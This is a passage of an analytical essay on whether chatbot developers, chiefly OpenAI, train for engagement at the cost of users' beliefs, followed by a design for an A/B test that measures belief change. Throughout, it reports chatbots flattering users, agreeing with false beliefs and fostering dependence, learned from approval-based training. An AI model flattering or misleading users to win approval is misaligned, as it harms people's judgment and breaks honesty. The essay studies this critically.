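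OpenAI's continued use of the method is stronger evidence of a priority than the launch of HH. The method did little for science or reasoning, so gains in those areas cannot explain why OpenAI kept using it, and the staff warnings suggest that the company knew of a risk. This is not proof, because people may prefer a reply for being clearer or more useful, and a developer that cared only about usefulness might also train on their choices. The account also relies on unnamed employees and leaves out how specific the warnings were and who heard them.

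LUPO may also help explain why GG already flattered users in March, before the April update added a new reward signal. If OpenAI trained earlier updates on users' choices between side-by-side responses, the model could have learned their preference for agreement from those choices. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

By the fall of 2025, OpenAI knew what user feedback can do. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", the label OpenAI had used in the spring for its response to the sycophancy crisis. He told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That goal alone does not show that OpenAI would accept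 more flattery, since a company can also gain users with faster replies or new features. But Turley presented the chatbot's manner as part of the problem.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The longer text that Low reposted adds that Altman's memo made this the company's top priority and gave first place on LM Arena as an example of the goal. Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it.

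The memo came about seven months after OpenAI publicly named user feedback as a likely cause of the flattery. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances feedback against expert review and safety systems. If those fixes work, OpenAI gives up little by relying more on user signals, and the memo reveals less about how it would choose when approval and honesty conflict. The memo does show that the company was willing to rely on its fixes under commercial pressure. If OpenAI had seen the April episode mainly as a lesson in how misleading users' approval can be, it probably would not have made winning more approval its first priority.

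OpenAI may be seeking as much engagement as possible among models that meet some minimum standard of safety, rather than trading the two off in a weighted sum. Under such a rule, a model below the minimum cannot launch however much it raises engagement, while a model above it can launch even if the experts would have preferred another. The events of October 2025 fit this pattern. OpenAI said it had cut by 65 percent the rate at which GPT-5's replies fell short of its guidance on mental health. In the same month it pushed for more daily users, and Altman said that ChatGPT could become friendlier again because the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. If OpenAI follows this rule, outsiders can infer roughly where the minimum lies from what it launches. It launched GPT-5.1 Instant despite that model's weaker results on emotional reliance, which suggests that the minimum does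 not require a new model to do at least as well as the previous one.

### The withdrawal of the model router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT. The router analyzed each message and sent it to either a fast, cheap model or a slower reasoning model. Four months later, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected reasoning themselves.

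The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that the router had reduced the number of daily active users. An unnamed source said this happened because reasoning models can take minutes to answer hard questions. On this account, the router gave people better answers, but OpenAI withdrew it because fewer of them came back.

Cost is an equally good explanation. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. Answers from reasoning models cost OpenAI more to produce, and free users pay nothing for them. The company kept the router for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan. If the only problem had been that people disliked waiting, subscribers would probably have disliked it too,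 although they may be more patient or ask harder questions.

In its December 11 release note, which Devicebase reproduces, OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) also reports that the aim was to give users more control over which model they use. This is the weakest of the explanations, since a switch for turning the router on or off would have given users more control than removing it. OpenAI also told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users prefer the standard chat experience, which is compatible with the reported fall in daily use.

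Even if daily use was decisive, the case differs from HH. A person who waits two minutes for a quick recipe has received worse service and can reasonably leave. Return visits and the user's interests conflict only when the slow answer would have been worth the wait. The router also served a safety function by sending conversations that showed signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI justified losing that function by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety benchmarks. To separate engagement from cost as motives, an outsider would need results from a test in which reasoning was equally slow but cost OpenAI no more than an instant reply. OpenAI has published no such results, so outsiders can infer little from the withdrawal about how much engagement influenced the decision.

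### Removing, restoring and retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI originally meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o altogether. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the August 7 release notes, which announced the retirement of GPT-4o and several other models. Removing a model that so many people loved is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not put engagement above all else. OpenAI may not have foreseen the reaction, so the removal does not clearly meet the condition that the developer knew what it was giving up. A single default model is also simpler to run and explain, which could account for the decision.

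OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o a few days later reveals more about its priorities. On August 4, the company had acknowledged instances in which the model failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called them rare. It still brought the model back for paying customers. The threat of lost revenue is an obvious motive, since Gizmodo noted that many users on Reddit said they were canceling their subscriptions.

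Revenue and the cost of running an additional model explain why OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers. More generous explanations for restoring it don't account for that limit, because they apply equally to free users. OpenAI's rulebook puts great weight on users' freedom, and adults who know that a chatbot is agreeable may reasonably choose to keep it. Abruptly taking away something that people rely on for comfort can also hurt them.

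Altman said at the time that OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o to decide when to retire it. OpenAI retired the model on February 13, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports OpenAI's figure that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and estimates that this meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times larger. OpenAI had also kept the share low by making GPT-5 the default and reserving GPT-4o for subscribers.

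OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is weak evidence that the company puts users' welfare above engagement, because so little engagement was at stake. If withdrawing a model reduces daily use by a tenth of a percent, developers with very different priorities will all withdraw it. Retiring GPT-4o in May 2025, when it was the default, would have been much stronger evidence.

By 2026 OpenAI also had a substitute for GPT-4o. It said it had taken account of users who missed that model's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounded. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth had slowed after GPT-5's release. ChatGPT reached 910 million weekly users early in 2026, short of the billion that OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. They told investors that growth had since recovered thanks to the two updates, which had made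 the model warmer and better at workplace tasks.

That statement shows that OpenAI's leaders regard warmth as a source of growth, or at least want investors to think so. It does not show that warmth caused the recovery, since the updates changed more than one thing at once. A chatbot can also become warmer without becoming sycophantic. A warm reply can still tell the would-be café owner that the savings will run out. Without a sycophancy score for each update, outsiders cannot tell whether the updates also made the chatbot more sycophantic.

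### Conduct beside stated principles

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In its August 2025 statement, the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

The October goal of 5 percent more daily active users is consistent with this statement, because a person who asks one question and leaves counts as much as one who stays all night. The two conflict when a user returns every day because the chatbot is flattering. Counting that user as a success is a mistake if the purpose is to help people reach their goals, and no one can detect the mistake from the daily total. OpenAI has said it is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it has not published one to compare with the growth target.

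The December memo is harder to reconcile with the August statement. A developer can learn from clicks without using them to measure success, but the memo gave first place on LM Arena as an example of what the company should achieve. LM Arena ranks models entirely by which of two replies people choose, so aiming for first place there is a way of measuring success by clicks.

The Model Spec addresses the model's conduct more than the company's. OpenAI's October 2025 edition compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and may push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Another section forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own, and neither users nor developers can override that rule. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved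 reply explains that the free plan may be enough.

This rule leaves a gap, because a model can increase return visits without having that goal if its developer repeatedly selects the training recipes that bring people back. In its March 2026 commentary on the rulebook, OpenAI partly closes the gap by tracing its own promise to optimize for user benefit to the same section. It also says it treats training that teaches behavior contrary to the rulebook as a serious bug. Withdrawing HH is consistent with that principle, but leaving GG as the default for months is less so, since Altman had already called the model too sycophantic.

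Advertising has made these commitments more important. When OpenAI set out its advertising principles in January 2026, it promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the promise will be hard to keep and hard for others to check, because small changes in engagement can be worth a great deal to a company that sells ads. It cites Meta, which reported that engagement rose 8 percent and advertising revenue rose 22 percent in the same quarter of 2025, though those totals do not show how much of the revenue growth came from engagement. In an essay reprinted by DT Next, a former OpenAI researcher suspects that the company's principles are already eroding. The researcher cites reports that OpenAI optimizes for daily active users, and infers that it probably does so by making the model more flattering. The reports are better evidence of the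 optimization than of the flattery, since OpenAI has many ways to attract users and had made its default model less flattering in August 2025.

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has taken a similar position on engagement. Its January 2026 constitution for its models says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is. Like OpenAI's statement, this allows for people coming back often if they do so for the right reasons, so counting visits cannot test whether either company follows its principle.

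Anthropic has published a measurement that comes closer to doing so. Its automated review of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of them, a result Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. Publishing such unflattering figures suggests that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but the figures do not show how it weighs honesty against engagement, because they do not measure how many return visits the company gave up, or would give up, to lower the rate.

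## Why the tests track ratings and return visits, not beliefs

A developer could check whether a chatbot gives people false confidence by asking test users how sure they are of their plans before and after a conversation. The A/B tests that OpenAI and Meta have described mostly record clicks, choices between replies, and visits instead. No developer appears to have said publicly why it doesn't measure beliefs. Several reasons are plausible, and some have good evidence behind them, but even a well-documented incentive to measure engagement doesn't prove why a particular company didn't measure beliefs.

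### Cost and speed

Engagement data is a by-product of running a chatbot. The servers record who sent each message and when, so a developer can query a database to count how many people in each arm of a test came back. The count includes people who would never answer a questionnaire. Ratings are less complete, because only some users click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they also cost almost nothing to collect.

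Unlike ratings and return visits, users' beliefs aren't recorded automatically, so a developer has to ask about them or infer them from what people write. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did both to study users' emotions. In November 2024, the company showed some users of ChatGPT's voice mode a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions, including whether they considered the chatbot a friend. It received 4,076 responses. The pop-up worked only on the website, but voice mode had at first been available only on phones, so the survey missed some of the people it was meant for.

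People also chose whether to respond, which can undo the benefit of random assignment in an A/B test. If a flattering version makes people more willing to fill out a form, the respondents in the two arms are no longer alike.

To infer users' emotions, OpenAI had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness and dependence, which took about 36 million classifications. Each one uses computing power, and some are wrong. The extra expense of studying users' minds, compared with counting visits, is therefore well documented. But a developer can survey a sample of users, provided it is large enough to detect a small effect. Expense is therefore a reason to measure beliefs in fewer people or fewer tests, but it does not explain why a developer would not measure them at all.

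Speed is also a well-documented concern. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Return visits can change within that time, and so can some beliefs. One conversation may persuade the would-be café owner that the plan is sound, and a question asked right afterward would detect the change. A two-week test would miss slower effects, such as overconfidence that builds up over a year of praise. It would also miss slow changes in retention, but companies handle that problem by predicting retention.

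### Revenue

The commercial reason has the most direct evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's success depends partly on turning ChatGPT into a lucrative business, which requires more and more people to use and pay for it. OpenAI itself says that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul". In a later essay on its business model, OpenAI reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and attributes the growth to a "flywheel" of computing power, research, products and monetization. It also says that advertising has value when people are close to a decision, which gives the company another reason to want users to bring their decisions to ChatGPT.

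A standard measure of what a user is worth shows how beliefs drop out of the calculation. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, define a user's expected remaining lifetime value as

E[ Σ m(t) × S(t) ],

summed over all future days t. Here m(t) is whatever the company counts, such as clicks on ads, and S(t) is 1 while the person still uses the service and 0 after they leave. Two people who click equally often and stay equally long have the same value, even if one of them has come to believe something false. A false belief affects the total only if it changes how much the person clicks or when they quit.

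The formula comes from work on a streaming service, and OpenAI has not published its own, but any company paid by subscribers or advertisers has a similar incentive. Revenue explains why return visits come first, but a company could still add a second measure that nobody expects to make money. OpenAI already pays for safety evaluations of that kind.

### A single criterion for launches

Large platforms often judge an experiment by an "overall evaluation criterion", one metric that determines whether a change counts as a success. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together wanted this metric to be simple, because managers stop trusting a number if nobody can explain why it moved.

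It is hard to combine a measure of beliefs with return visits in a single metric, because someone would have to decide how much false confidence to accept for a one-percentage-point gain in return visits. Teams can avoid that argument by leaving beliefs out. The preference for one simple metric is documented for online platforms in general, but applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation, since OpenAI has described looking at several engagement metrics together with offline evaluations and expert opinion.

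Companies also weigh other factors before a launch, so a developer could keep its main criterion and use a belief measure only as a warning, much as OpenAI counted sycophantic replies in its tests of GPT-5. The wish for one criterion is therefore a better explanation for why beliefs are not the main metric than for why they are missing altogether.

### Deciding which changes are good

More return visits are almost always good for the developer, but it isn't obvious whether a change in users' beliefs is good or bad. Suppose a new version leaves people who are planning a business 10 points less confident in their plans, on a scale from 0 to 100. That is an improvement only if most of the plans were bad, and the developer would have to assess the plans to know.

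Some questions also have different answers for different people. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, treats a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A developer can sometimes check beliefs against the facts, but to judge the other two it needs to know what the person values, which a transcript seldom shows. The study therefore mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone, rather than whether it did.

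Experts disagree even about easier questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated the model's replies to people in distress agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. One might expect professional training to produce more agreement about these replies than about a career change or a marriage.

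There is no agreed standard for judging users' beliefs, but it is conjecture that this has stopped developers from measuring them. It is also only a partial explanation, because many beliefs are either right or wrong. For example, a developer can check whether users understand that savings covering three months' rent will not cover twelve, without deciding what makes a good life.

### Fear of creating evidence

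A developer that found its chatbot was spreading false beliefs would create a record that a plaintiff could use in court. An A/B test showing that one version produced more delusions than another would help the plaintiff prove both that the chatbot caused harm and that the company knew. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) notes that two law groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output.

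No public document or witness shows that any developer has avoided measuring beliefs for this reason, so the idea is conjecture. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 partly contradicts it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his life, sued the company in August, and in October it published estimates of how many of its users were in distress. Failing to look for harm is also a legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that a responsible company would have looked.

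Still, a treatment effect from a randomized test would show that ChatGPT caused users' distress, which a count of distressed users does not. A cautious lawyer could therefore be comfortable with the count but not the treatment effect.

### Predicting six months from one week

Companies use the first week of return visits to predict later use, not as a goal in itself. Sigerson and colleagues describe the typical problem as using seven days of clicks, comments and visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later. A short-run measure used this way is called a surrogate metric.

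The simplest surrogate is the short-run effect on the same outcome, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary. Suppose earlier tests showed that gains in daily use typically shrink to 40 percent of their initial size after six months. If a new version raises daily use by 0.5 percent in its first week, the developer predicts a lasting gain of 0.2 percent. A more elaborate surrogate combines several measures:

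predicted long-run effect = b₁ × Δ₁ + b₂ × Δ₂ + …,

where each Δ is the short-run effect on one measure, such as clicks or return visits, and each b is a weight learned from past data.

The weights are hard to learn. People who click a lot also tend to stay for years, but this is partly because they have more free time, so getting someone to click more may not make them stay. The workshop's experts preferred to learn the weights from long experiments, where random assignment removes this problem. A company then needs at least as many long experiments as there are weights, and few companies have that many.

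Simple surrogates still work well for their purpose. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short run and the long run. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, managers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant gain had turned into a significant loss, or the reverse, and found none. The size of an effect is less stable. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily use by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent later.

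Companies usually end a test early if it goes badly and reserve long experiments for their most important changes, so the existing long experiments are not a fair sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also list cases in which reversals are more common, including changes to content quality, the case most relevant to flattery.

The clearest example is Facebook, which kept a randomly chosen group of users on a version of its feed with fewer rules for demoting low-quality posts. A group kept on a different version for months or years is called a holdout. The rules that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, the users with fewer rules were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less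 active. A manager who looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality rules reduced engagement.

YouTube found the same pattern in reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that still had the old ranking. In another experiment, Bing deliberately gave some people worse search results. They made more effort to refine their queries, which could look like engagement in a short test, but they gradually lost confidence in the product and came back less often.

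Flattery, like clickbait, pleases people immediately and may disappoint them later. The gain in daily return that employees reported for HH might therefore have turned into a loss if OpenAI had kept the model for a year, but nobody can know because the company withdrew it within days. Readers usually discover within seconds that a misleading headline led to a poor article, but someone whose bad business plan ChatGPT has praised may need months to find out. Any reversal for flattery could thus take longer than it did at Facebook, or might not happen.

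A surrogate can also stop working because the developer relies on it. One expert at the workshop described "metric gaming", in which a company notices that people who are active after seven days are usually still active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification on the seventh day. Activity on that day rises but no longer predicts activity after 60 days. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained HH on thumbs-up clicks and then judged it partly by the same measure.

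### Would long-run retention solve the problem?

One proposal is to judge changes by whether people still use the product six months or two years later. This would be an improvement, because it would have led Facebook to the right conclusion about its quality rules and would penalize a chatbot whose compliments become tiresome.

Many metrics ignore people who leave. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that adds more advertisements. They took two weeks of real click data from 41,768 users and added artificial effects, so that people clicked on the new ads at first, then stopped noticing them, while some quit in annoyance. A one-week analysis showed a gain of 0.32 in clicks. The estimated long-run effect among people who stayed was close to zero (0.02), so the change looked harmless. When the researchers included people who had left, the estimated effect was −0.70, a loss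 for the service. Because the researchers built the departures into the simulation, the study shows that this mistake is possible, but not how often companies make it.

But a metric can predict retention accurately without measuring what users believe. Suppose a developer has a surrogate metric that has correctly predicted six-month retention in a hundred past experiments. The developer tests two versions of its chatbot. One helps people who are planning a café work out their costs, and the other tells them they are bound to succeed. Each raises six-month retention by one percentage point. The surrogate correctly gives both versions the same score, because it was built only to predict retention. The second version would score as a success even if people came back because it gave them false confidence.

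Defenders of retention as a metric reply that people eventually leave a product that misleads them. Bing's experiment supports this view, and OpenAI relies on a similar idea when it treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But retention data will show this only if users discover they were misled, connect the error with the chatbot, and have a better product to switch to, all before the developer stops measuring. People who search for a train time quickly find out whether the result was any good, but a café owner misled by a chatbot may go broke a year later, blame the location or the economy, and keep using the chatbot.

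The best evidence on whether people notice comes from Sharma and colleagues, who examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending their partner a message it had drafted, ratings were far below average, and many of these users expressed regret.

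Ratings therefore seem to fall when people realize something has gone wrong, not when they have merely been misled. The evidence is limited, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. The researchers also used expressions of regret to help identify actions against a user's values, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. And a thumbs-up doesn't show that someone will stay for a year. Even so, the finding about false beliefs weakens the defenders' reply, because people who are pleased with a false belief have no reason to leave.

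Even in extreme cases, people have kept using a chatbot after it began to mislead them. Moore and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship between the user and the chatbot. Because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed, the study cannot show how many others noticed a problem early and quit. Many participants came from a support group, which suggests that they eventually recognized the harm, but often only after thousands of messages.

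Even a measure meant to reduce engagement can produce a lasting increase. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed a random group of users videos in which celebrities told them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers believe that the platform's algorithm learned from the campaign that these users liked celebrity videos and kept recommending similar ones. Judged by lasting engagement, the campaign succeeded, although it did the opposite of what the platform intended. The study did not measure sleep or ask whether users regretted staying up, so it does not prove that they were worse off.

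Long-run retention should catch flattery that people grow tired of. It will not catch flattery that they go on believing.

### What developers have studied

Developers do some research on how chatbots affect people. OpenAI surveyed users and analyzed conversations in a joint project with the MIT Media Lab. For the survey, OpenAI compared 1,743 responses from especially heavy users of voice mode with 2,333 from randomly chosen voice mode users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

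The project also included a randomized experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The two voices differed partly in their system prompts, so the experiment tested a behavior policy, as a developer's A/B test does. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

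People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others, even after the researchers accounted for where they started on these measures. But the researchers didn't assign people to long or short use, so something else, such as a bad month, may explain both the longer use and the worse outcomes. Comparisons between voice and text are more reliable in principle. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed.

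The engaging voice led people to talk for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use makes people more dependent, then comparing them "for the same amount of daily use" leaves out part of the harm that an engaging voice could cause. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

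OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with MIT, reports that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of people and that its effects "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". The average result of an A/B test could hide serious harm to these people, just as it may have hidden the users who disliked HH.

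OpenAI published this work in March 2025, a month before it released HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet routinely searching conversations for signs of distress. It was doing so by October. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

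These estimates are rough, because errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test finds every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among a million people, it will find 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its numbers may change considerably as its methods improve. The estimates also count only how many people in distress use ChatGPT and don't measure its effect on them. Some were surely unwell before they used it, and others may have become worse, or better, because of it.

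Anthropic has come closer to measuring beliefs. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work there, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude models to rate them so that no person had to read them. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 2,000 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of those users went on believing it. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were riskier, with about 8 percent showing moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. Distorted beliefs usually arose because Claude agreed with what the user already suspected, not because it made things up.

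The ratings were within one step of human judgments more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who changed their mind the following week. The true number of people misled could therefore be higher, or it could be lower if the rating model counted politeness as belief.

The team also checked whether Anthropic's own training rewards this behavior. It wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the ones that scored highest on a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people favor. Choosing by score barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training on such a model would therefore neither worsen the problem much nor fix it, at least on these artificial prompts.

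The Anthropic study lacks a randomized comparison. In the rated conversations, signs of disempowerment became more common from about June 2025, soon after the company released new models. The researchers could not tell whether the models were responsible, because the people giving ratings and their topics were also changing. Anthropic could find out by randomly assigning users to two versions of Claude and applying the same ratings to both groups.

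No developer appears to have published results from a live A/B test on how its chatbot affects users' beliefs. The tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 measured how often the chatbot flattered people or encouraged them to depend on it. OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, a newer feature that is part of its work on recognizing risks that emerge only over time, but this too measures approval. The live trial of Ash came closer, because the signs of therapeutic progress it tracked may reflect changes in how people see themselves. But a person can voice a new insight that is false, and the trial did not check whether users had come to see themselves more accurately.

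## What it would take to measure effects on beliefs

A developer could test whether an agreeable chatbot changes what people believe by adding a survey to an ordinary A/B test. The test could compare two behavior policies on the same model, using system prompts that differ by a few sentences. Under the candid policy, the chatbot warns the would-be café owner about the savings, and under the agreeable policy it praises the plan. A company like OpenAI could run this test, but the test would need far more people than academics usually recruit and would still miss some kinds of influence.

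### Choosing the outcomes

Beliefs can change in several ways, so the developer should decide in advance what to measure. To measure accuracy, it can ask users questions with known answers, such as how many new cafés close within three years. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment that scored accuracy and confidence together. People judged statements before and after using either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Confidence in a correct belief scored above zero, confidence in a wrong belief scored below zero, and no leaning either way scored zero. Someone who went from firmly wrong to undecided would therefore improve on this scale, a change that a count of right answers would miss.

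The developer should also record how certain users are, separately from whether they are right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability but sees only evidence that fits what they already think. This reasoner grows more certain of a wrong hypothesis without getting closer to the truth. A developer that counted only right answers would miss this increase in certainty.

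A chatbot can make people's opinions more extreme even on questions with no right answer, and the average opinion can hide this. Suppose half the users rate their support for a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60, and the chatbot agrees with everyone. If the first half moves to 30 and the second to 70, the average stays at 50, although the typical distance from the midpoint has doubled. The developer should measure that distance, or how far each person moved in the direction they already leaned. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) takes the second approach, measuring people's confidence in their initial leaning along with their decisions and their beliefs about others.

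The last outcome is self-assessment. The developer can ask people how good their plan is, or how their judgment compares with other people's. To tell whether a higher self-rating is mistaken, the developer can have reviewers grade a sample of the plans without knowing which chatbot each person used.

If a developer measures four independent outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, the probability that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The developer can reduce this risk by naming one main outcome beforehand or by applying a stricter threshold to all four.

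### Running the test

The developer randomly divides users into two arms but leaves everyone on the existing policy at first. It invites a random subsample of each arm to take a short survey, and only then switches on the two policies. Because nobody has experienced a difference when the first survey is taken, the policies cannot affect who answers it.

The closest precedent is a Facebook experiment around the 2020 presidential election, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). Facebook recruited 23,377 American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. Participants could take two surveys before the experiment and three during it. For three months, the researchers showed half of them less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on eight attitude measures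 the researchers had publicly registered before the data were available, including political extremity and belief in false claims.

They also checked every day that the treatment was working. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. A chatbot developer could do the same by scoring a sample of each arm's replies for sycophancy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Without that check, finding no effect on beliefs could mean that the two policies produced similar replies.

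The surveys should continue for months, because effects can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first but by only 1.9 points months later. The effects of daily praise might build up instead. Surveys after a week, two months and six months could show whether the effects fade or grow, and another survey after the policies end would show which effects last.

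Finally, the developer should analyze everyone in their assigned arm, including people who barely used the chatbot or quit. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) shows why. On the day of the 2012 US election, Facebook showed some users a banner encouraging them to vote. Some of them also got a phone notification, which led people to log in who would otherwise have stayed away. Among those who logged in, the two groups then differed in age, so the researchers compared everyone they had assigned, whether or not they had logged in.

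This approach keeps the benefit of randomization but makes the measured effect smaller. If the agreeable policy shifts beliefs by 0.04 standard deviations among people who discuss their plans and opinions, and only half of users do so, the average effect across all users is 0.02. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Because the effect is half as large, the developer needs four times as many people to detect it.

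### How many people it takes

For a survey outcome, the number of respondents needed in each arm is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, which means accepting a 5 percent risk of declaring an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

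The developer has to choose the smallest effect worth detecting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026) provides a benchmark. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy shifted those views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. That is a small change for one person, but 1 percent of the 910 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2026 is about 9 million people.

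To detect a slightly smaller effect of 0.028 standard deviations, the developer needs 15.68 / 0.028², or 20,000, respondents per arm. If answers on a 100-point confidence scale have a standard deviation of 25, this effect is 0.7 points. OpenAI has not published the response rate for surveys inside ChatGPT, but if it were 2 percent, OpenAI would have to invite one million users per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take 156,800 respondents per arm, and therefore 7.84 million invitations.

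A rare outcome that the developer can detect in its logs needs no survey, but it needs many users. If a share p₁ of users has the outcome under one policy and p₂ under the other, the number per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

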